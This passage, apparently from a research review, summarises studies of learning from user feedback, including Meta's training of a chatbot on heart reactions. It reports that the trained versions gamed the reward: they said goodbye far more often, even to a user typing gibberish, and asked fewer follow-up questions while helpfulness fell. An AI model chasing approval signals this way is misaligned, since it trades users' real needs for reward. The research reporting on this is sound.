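The figures for real conversations are uncertain, though, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with people (kappa of 0.24). On answers that the researchers deliberately corrupted, where agreement was much better (0.81), feedback still raised the share of problems fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback to revise individual answers, not to train a model.

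At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on real users' approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart reactions that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the predicted hearts a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

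Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. As with the polite shoppers, the feedback rewarded a warm ending in place of a good result. The version with the larger weight used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye in every message to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

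Hearts are also rare, at about one per 1,000 messages. Han and colleagues used 100,000 of them to train the reward model. An assistant would need about 100 million messages to collect that many, which would take more than 2,700 years with a single user who sends 100 messages a day.
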